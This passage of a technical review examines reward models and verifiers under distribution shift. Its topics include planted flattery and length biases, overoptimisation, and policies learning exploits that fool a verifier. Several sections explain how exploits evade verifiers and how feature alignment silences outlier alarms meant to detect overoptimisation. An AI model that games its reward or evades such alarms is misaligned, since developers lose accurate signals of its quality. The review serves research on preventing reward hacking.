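Overall independence is the same condition as demographic parity, so Zhao and Gordon's lower bound applies to it. If 70% of long answers and 50% of short ones are good, a verifier whose verdicts are independent of length must have error rates on long and short answers that add up to at least 20%. Independence within each label does not force this error, because perfect verdicts satisfy it regardless of the percentage of good answers in each group.

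Choosing the wrong penalty made classifiers perform worse in the experiments. Veitch and colleagues planted a signal in product reviews by altering the words "the" and "a", and trained a classifier to predict the review score. Reviewers write a text to explain their score, so the conditional penalty was the right one. Reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predictions with the best conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best overall penalty, which also lowered accuracy. In another task where the conditional penalty was right, predicting whether a product was clothing, the overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes in sentiment than no penalty at all.

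The right penalty, in this case the overall one, also made accuracy much more stable when the link between sentiment and helpfulness reversed between training and test. An ordinary classifier did worse than chance after the reversal. The penalty lowered accuracy somewhat on data like the training set, because the classifier could no longer use the link.

Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best invariant predictor on the source is also the best invariant predictor on the target. One condition is that the source and target have the same label mix, P_S(Y) = P_T(Y), and the researchers balanced their test sets to satisfy it. A rise in pass rate from 30% on the source to 80% on the target breaks this condition.

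They also warn against treating V as a domain label. Every value of V occurs in the labelled data, but the target domain does not. In their example, a classifier trained on reviews from one website may need to ignore a review's star rating but has no reason to be invariant to the website. Similarly, a reward model may need to ignore length but has no reason to be invariant to the generator. Making a sound solution longer doesn't make it more correct, whereas a better generator does write more correct solutions.

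### Flattery, length and other planted biases

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied both penalties to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. To study flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained a policy against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which all 50 responses contained the phrase.

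| Reward model | Always flatters |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.67% |
| Overall penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The theory predicts this order because the label determined where the phrase went, so independence should hold within each label. The test is narrow, however, because the user in the prompt template suggests the correct answer, so agreeing wasn't a mistake. The experiment therefore measures attachment to a stock phrase more than willingness to endorse falsehoods.

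The results on product and film reviews are less consistent. Wang and colleagues filtered each dataset so that every positive review mentioned one concept, such as food or music. This filtering created the association between the concept and positive reviews, a situation that again favours the conditional penalty. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy from about 70% to well over 90%, but on shoe reviews only the conditional penalty helped. On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but lowered accuracy from about 74% to about 60%, while the overall penalty raised it to 88%. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off for future work.

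The researchers divided responses into bins by length and penalised differences between the bins. Across many training settings, policies trained with either version of the penalty won more comparisons against the starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. A developer can't know in advance which version will work better, but can compare them here because labelled data is available for every value of the attribute.

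### When the shortcut and the goal always go together

Training a reward model to be invariant to a named attribute requires data in which the attribute doesn't always match the label. In the length example, the old generator's sound solutions are all long and its flawed ones are all short. An overall penalty on length would make the reward model give sound and flawed solutions the same scores. A conditional penalty would do nothing, because there are no long, flawed solutions to compare with the short, flawed ones.

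Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much separation a reward model needs. They used a dataset with two kinds of prompt, some asking for help and others trying to provoke harmful replies. Each pair of responses had two labels, one for which response was more helpful and one for which was more harmless. In the original dataset, requests for help have only helpfulness labels, and prompts meant to provoke harm have only harmlessness labels. They mixed in the other labels to vary the share of examples where prompt and objective matched, from half to all.

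The comparison covered three models, all of which received the objective as an input. The first attached the objective to the text. The second computed shared features and had a separate reward head for each of the two objectives. The third added an adversary that tried to predict the objective from the shared features, while the features were trained to make that prediction fail. The objective was a proxy for the kind of prompt, which the training data did not record.

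On test cases where the prompt and objective didn't match, separate heads were more accurate than a single head, and adding an adversary improved accuracy further. The adversary helped most when mismatches were rare in the training data, but when there were none, all three models scored below 55%, barely better than guessing.

Ordinary reward models have the same weakness even when the correlation is well short of perfect. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and varied the correlation between these qualities in training. They tested each model on pairs like those in training and on pairs where the qualities were negatively correlated.

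| Correlation in training | Similar pairs | Pairs with negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs barely changes, so a developer who checks only those would miss most of the problem. In the full dataset, the correlation is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changes to the model have inherent limits, and recommend collecting preferences on responses that are deliberately varied one factor at a time.

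### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Because developers can't list every shortcut in advance, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method meant to work without a list. It splits a response's features into z_c, meant to hold what matters for the reward, and z_n, for everything else. The reward head takes only z_c as input. An adversary learns to predict the preference from z_n, while a gradient reversal layer trains the features to make that prediction fail. Further losses limit how much information each part can hold and require the two together to reconstruct the original features.

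CausalRM uses DANN's technique for a different purpose. It has no target data or domain discriminator, so it doesn't force scores to have the same distribution for the old and new generators.

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with two methods that require the attribute to be known, ODIN (which has separate heads for quality and length) and the MMD penalty of Wang and colleagues. They measured accuracy on pairs from unfamiliar maths benchmarks and how much the average score varied with length. They also added a stock opening phrase to dialogue data, mostly in preferred responses, then tested on unfamiliar dialogue benchmarks where preferred and rejected responses were equally likely to have it.

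| | Maths accuracy | Variation with length | Dialogue accuracy, planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 83.0% | – | 53.9% |
| ODIN | 83.2% | 0.12 | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | 83.6% | 0.09 | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 0.03 | 61.2% |

CausalRM was also more sensitive to correctness than an ordinary reward model. When the researchers replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one and left the rest of the solution unchanged, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. This check matters because a model that gave every response the same score would pass any test of invariance.

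It is less clear why the adversary helps. If length predicts preference in the training data, the adversary pushes length out of z_n along with everything else that predicts preference. That step doesn't keep length out of z_c, the only part the reward head uses. The limit on information in z_c may do more to keep length out. Still, removing the adversary from the full design lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar maths benchmarks from 85.6% to 81.5%, below the ordinary reward model.

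The maths tests varied the problems more than the model that generated the solutions, since CodeLlama-7B generated all the solutions in the unfamiliar benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues trained policies against the reward models, the policy trained with CausalRM reached 89.6% final-answer accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 83.1% for the ordinary reward model and 88.5% for the best competitor.

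They also prove that z_c can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, from data in several environments, assuming that the environments differ only in their spurious features. This assumption fails when one environment has a stronger generator, because a stronger generator writes more correct solutions and so also changes the distribution of the features that the reward depends on.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove similar results with and without a named attribute. When the attribute is named, they define the features worth keeping as those independent of it. This is a problem if the attribute is length and longer solutions really are sounder on average, because soundness then depends on length and the definition excludes it.

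When the attribute is unknown, the proof relies on differences between labellers. Every labeller must care about all the features that matter, and no spurious feature may influence every labeller. If every labeller is biased towards long answers, the method will treat length as part of what people want.

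## Can alignment keep up with a generator trained against the verifier?

Domain adaptation assumes that the target domain, here the generator's outputs, doesn't change in response to the adapted verifier. This assumption fails in reinforcement learning, because the verifier's scores train the generator. Each time the developer adapts the verifier to the generator's latest outputs, the new scores change the generator, and its new outputs become the next target domain.

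Training a generator against the verifier makes the verifier's flaws more harmful over time. A kind of mistake the verifier overlooks may be rare in the generator's old outputs, but if it earns a high score, training makes it common.

### When predictions change the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose use changes the data they have to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters θ, and judge the model by its loss on that distribution:

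PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[ loss(θ; x, y) ]

One special case, strategic classification, closely resembles reinforcement learning. Loan applicants, for example, change their details to get a better score without becoming more likely to repay. Similarly, a policy may pad its solutions because the verifier gives longer ones higher scores, without making them more likely to be correct.

The usual response is to retrain on the data that the last model produced:

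θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E_D(θ_t)[ loss(θ; x, y) ]

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. The Wasserstein distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, with ε < γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves and β measures how smooth it is. Without such a condition, retraining can cycle. In one of their examples, the true value is 1 when the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. A verifier could cycle similarly if the policy learns to write long, flawed solutions, the retrained verifier penalises length, and the policy switches to short, flawed ones.

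A policy in training may well violate the condition, since a slight change in the scores can change which flaw is rewarded most. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a stability result for mixtures of models that holds for any D. But stability concerns the verifier's errors and not the quality of the outputs, so a policy can write only bad outputs while the verifier makes no errors, because it correctly rejects them all.

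These guarantees don't apply to alignment, because they assume retraining on labelled pairs (x, y) from D(θ_t), and alignment uses only x from that distribution. The theory also assumes that the same verifier always produces the same distribution. That is reasonable if every round of reinforcement learning starts from the same initial policy, but if training continues from the latest policy, its outputs also depend on all the earlier verifiers.

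### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy trains against a fixed reward model for too long. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. When the researchers optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell even as the proxy score kept rising, a pattern they call overoptimisation.

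They found that the gold score followed simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its initial state. For picking the best of n responses and for reinforcement learning, these are

R_best-of-n(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

with separate constants α and β for each method. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) in the first case and at d = e^(α/β − 1) in the second. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before doing harm. The first formula, chosen on data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

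Gao and colleagues blame the decline mainly on outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it stops improving answers.

Overoptimisation still occurs with newer models and other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on medical questions using a rubric-based proxy score, and measured their gold score on a different medical benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

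*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a faster collapse in a legal reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. Those accuracies come from only 84 test questions, but the fully trained model also scored 43 points lower than the original on a set of 320. Its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

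Proxy reward errors do the most damage when they affect the best outputs. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies with errors at different levels of response quality. The policy's win rate collapses as optimisation continues if the proxy scores the highest-quality responses incorrectly. But a proxy that ranks just the top 10% correctly brings the win rate close to the optimum, even if it scores most of the rest incorrectly.

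### An exploit that alignment can't remove

Suppose half of the old generator's outputs are correct and the verifier classifies every output correctly. The generator then learns to produce a kind of wrong output that the verifier accepts. After more training, 90% of its outputs are of this kind and the other 10% are correct, and the old verifier accepts all of them.

The developer now aligns the features of old and new outputs. If alignment is perfect and the verifier still makes no errors on the old outputs, it must accept half of the new ones too. At most 10 of every 100 new outputs are correct, so at least 40 of the 50 it accepts are exploits. In general, if π_S is the old pass rate and e the share of exploits among the new outputs, then

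accepted exploits, as a share of all outputs ≥ π_S + e − 1

For an old pass rate of 50%, this gives:

| Exploits among new outputs | Accepted exploits, share of all outputs | Exploits among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least 0% | at least 0% |
| 75% | at least 25% | at least 50% |
| 90% | at least 40% | at least 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

Alignment reduces the damage here, since the old verifier accepted all 90 exploits. But a policy that writes only exploits would still get half of them accepted. A developer who tracks the acceptance rate would see 50% on both the old and the new outputs, with no sign of a problem.

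Whether more reinforcement learning would now discourage the exploit depends on which outputs alignment has matched. In the best case, the verifier accepts all 10 correct outputs and 40 exploits, so the average reward is 1 for a correct output and 0.44 for an exploit. This favours correct outputs, but the accepted exploits earn just as much, so the policy could learn to produce more exploits like them. In the worst case, the verifier accepts 50 exploits and no correct outputs, and training teaches the policy to stop producing correct outputs. The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

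Reweighting the source classes would make matters worse. The method of Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimates the new pass rate from the verifier's verdicts. The old verifier is perfect on the old outputs and accepts every new one, so the method estimates a pass rate of 100%. It then aligns the new outputs with correct old ones only, and the verifier still accepts all 90 exploits.

### Losing the alarm

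Exploits often look unusual in a reward model's features, so developers can use this to detect them. *InfoRM* (2024) describes a reward model that compresses each response into a small set of features. Responses from an overoptimised policy consistently appeared as outliers in those features. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of overoptimisation.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) develops this into a statistical test. The test flags a response as an outlier if it would be very improbable under the distribution of responses from before reinforcement learning. A summary measure called MOP indicates how severe the problem is. MOP detected the appearance of outliers during training across several language models and datasets.

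Perfect alignment would disable any such alarm that runs on the aligned features. If the alarm goes off for 1% of old outputs, it also goes off for 1% of new ones, because the features have the same distribution. In the example, it would flag one output in 100 even though 90 are exploits. DANN's domain discriminator is a detector of unfamiliar outputs, and the reversed gradient removes the features the discriminator uses.

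A developer can keep the alarm by running it on a separate network that the domain loss doesn't affect. The alarm still wouldn't separate exploits from progress, because a policy that has learned a better method of proof also writes outputs unlike the old ones, so a person or a stronger model has to grade the flagged outputs.

*MetaRM* (2024) responds to a different warning sign, which is that the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt become more alike as the policy changes. It uses unlabelled responses from the new policy to train the reward model to tell them apart again. This doesn't force old and new responses to have the same features, but widening the gap between scores doesn't help if the reward model gives the wrong response the higher score.

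### Errors with no old counterpart

Alignment has to match every new output with old ones, even if none of the old ones resembles it. A related problem is open-set adaptation, where the target contains classes that don't occur in the source, such as pictures of horses when the classifier was trained only on cats and dogs. Methods for this problem typically try to leave such examples unaligned and label them "unknown".

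The source contains wrong outputs, but an exploit may have nothing in common with them except being wrong. The policy learned to write the exploit because it scored well, so its features probably start out close to those of correct outputs. The domain loss does not favor moving exploits, rather than unusual correct outputs, to the side that the verifier classifies as wrong.

A verifier could instead reject whatever is unfamiliar, but it would then also reject correct solutions of a new kind. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) distinguish between soundness errors, where a verifier accepts a wrong step, and completeness errors, where it rejects a correct one. They argue that completeness errors are often less harmful when a verifier guides generation, because the system can run the generator again. Completeness errors are more harmful in reinforcement learning, where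 each rejection trains the policy to avoid similar solutions. A verifier that rejected everything unfamiliar would therefore train the policy away from anything the old generator couldn't do.

### Do frequent small realignments help?

Realigning more often does not keep the gap small if the labelled source stays fixed. Wu and Choudhury realigned their reward model after every epoch, but their labelled source was always the original set of preference pairs. Although the policy changes little between two updates, each alignment has to close the full gap between those pairs and the policy's current outputs, and that gap keeps growing as the policy trains.

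The developer could instead use the previous round's outputs as the source, with the current verifier's verdicts as labels. Each gap would then be small. But if alignment is perfect and the verifier reproduces those verdicts, every round hands its acceptance rate on to the next:

a_0 = a_1 = a_2 = … = a_k

In the example, the verifier ends up accepting 50% of outputs, whether the exploits spread in one step or in 90, and at least 40% of all outputs are still exploits that it accepts. If alignment is only approximate, the acceptance rate can drift a little in each round, but without labels there is no reason for it to drift towards the true pass rate.

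It can also be hard to tell whether a step is small. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy had fallen to 33% by step 45, although the logged KL divergence was still only about 0.007.

With fresh labels in every round, smaller steps do help. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to k rounds, each with a new reward model and each covering a distance of d/k:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain over a single round is βd log k, so going from 1 round to 10 helps as much as going from 10 to 100. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds.

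In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, with a gold reward model labelling the current policy's responses in each round. After one round, the gold score fell below zero when the policy moved far enough from its initial state. After four rounds, it stayed positive, at least when each round restarted from the initial policy. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every design.

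Pooling the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy each round gave the best results. When training continued from the latest policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues used a policy with only 410 million parameters, so larger models might recover better. Even so, a developer should probably update the reward model before the policy learns an exploit, or return to an earlier policy if it already has.

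### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons towards what the current policy writes. For a prompt s with responses a and b, the weight is

w = [ π_new(a | s) · π_new(b | s) ] / [ π_old(a | s) · π_old(b | s) ]

A developer can calculate this exactly because a language model assigns a probability to any text. After the policy trains on 100,000 samples, the reward model retrains on the same labels with new weights, and the cycle repeats.

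On a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time after three such stages, compared with 62.9% for standard PPO. On a chatbot task, the gain was only about 3 points for each of two policies.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the weights. The method also resets the value function, which PPO uses to estimate future reward. In addition, it changes the KL penalty, so that the policy has to stay close to its latest version instead of its first. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately on the summarisation task, with one run each:

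| | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with new KL penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

The new KL penalty alone produces about two thirds of the improvement. To stop a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers also raise each weight to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so the reward model trains on almost unweighted data. Isolating the effect of the weights would require retraining the reward model without them, which neither of the two partial versions does.

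In the exploit example, suppose one old output in 1,000 already had the flaw. Out of 10,000 old comparisons, about 10 would pair an exploit with a correct output, with the exploit labeled as worse. So few examples might have little effect on an ordinary reward model. In principle, full weights would make each one count 180 times, enough for them to dominate the training, while flattened weights would make each count only 1.005 times.

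Reweighting the old data can't help if the flaw never occurred in it. The method also requires the probabilities the old policy assigned to its responses, which a developer doesn't have for comparisons collected from other people's models.

### Fresh labels on current outputs

Grading the policy's current outputs addresses the exploit directly. In the example, a random sample of 20 outputs would contain about 18 exploits. The grader has to recognise them as wrong, and the developer has to keep paying for new labels as the policy changes.

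Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how many labels this takes. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and gave each output a written assessment and a score. The rewards came from a proxy, which was a copy of the model being trained. Without expert feedback, the policies overoptimised within a few hundred steps.

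The most effective method trained the proxy to reproduce the expert's full assessments of the policy's current outputs. For the stories, 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more every 500 steps recovered about 80% of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. With 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more every 800 steps, the proxy recovered all of it. Putting the feedback into the proxy's prompt took fewer labels but recovered at most about 35%.

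Fresh labels did not prevent overoptimisation when the proxy predicted only the expert's score. This proxy received as many labels as the largest version above, and each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps every time. Ordinary reward models may have the same problem, since they also learn without written explanations. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a language model may judge more consistently than human experts.

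Theory also gives a reason to collect labels while the verifier is in use. Balcan and colleagues treat verification as online learning, in which the verifier judges one solution after another and is told after each where the first mistake was. Their bounds on the number of errors hold for any sequence of solutions, so they would also cover a policy trained to fool the verifier. The bounds assume that some verifier in the chosen class is always right and that the class is simple enough by a measure the paper defines.

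They also construct a case where labels collected beforehand are much less useful. The learned verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and the generator then makes a new attempt containing a mistake that was very rare in the training data. For the same number of examples, the soundness error rate can then be higher by a factor proportional to the VC dimension of the verifier class.

### Verifiers that write their verdict

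Another remedy is to train a verifier that relies less on the habits of one generator. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter language model to check translations of problems into formal logic. The model reads the problem and the translation, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" rather than "No". A logic solver provided the training labels by testing whether each translation was equivalent to a reference version. The researchers also trained the model on 732 subtle errors made by editing correct translations, for example by reversing a comparison.

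They compared this generative verifier with an outcome reward model and a process reward model built on the same language model. The table shows AUROC, the probability that a faithful translation gets a higher score than an unfaithful one. The last four rows show results for styles of logic problem that did not appear in training.

| | Generative verifier | Without the edited errors | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
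|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.762 | 0.756 |
| ProverQA | 0.964 | 0.822 | 0.528 | 0.588 |
| MALLS | 0.925 | 0.826 | 0.509 | 0.797 |
| FOLIO | 0.830 | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.774 |
| LogicNLI | 0.642 | 0.593 | 0.577 | 0.559 |

The full version transferred better than either reward model to every new style, using no data from the target. Without the edited errors, the generative verifier did worse than the process reward model on FOLIO. This comparison may overstate the benefit of the edited errors, because the unfaithful translations in the new styles were also made by editing correct ones, whereas a policy's exploits may not resemble small edits.

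A verifier can also rank answers well and still give wrong verdicts. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues warn that a large change of style can shift the scores, so that a threshold chosen on familiar problems no longer works.

No policy trained against this verifier, and robustness to a new style is different from robustness to optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on generative reward models that reason before they answer. These models consistently beat answer-only models on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them. In Ye and Benton's experiments, however, the proxies that wrote out full assessments withstood optimisation much better than the one that gave only a score. Those proxies received fresh labels throughout, which may explain the difference.

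### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare feature alignment with any of these remedies while a policy trains against the verifier. Ackermann and colleagues compared reweighting with several methods, including one that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the new policy's responses, but did not test feature alignment.

*SIFT* (2026) comes closest to training a detector to be invariant in this sense. The detector checks whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, and its training uses DANN's adversarial penalty to remove information about which of several training environments an example came from. *SIFT* notes that this doesn't guarantee invariance to transformations absent from training, and tests the detector separately for that reason. A policy trained against a verifier is likely to produce such transformations, because it is rewarded for the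 ones that fool the verifier.
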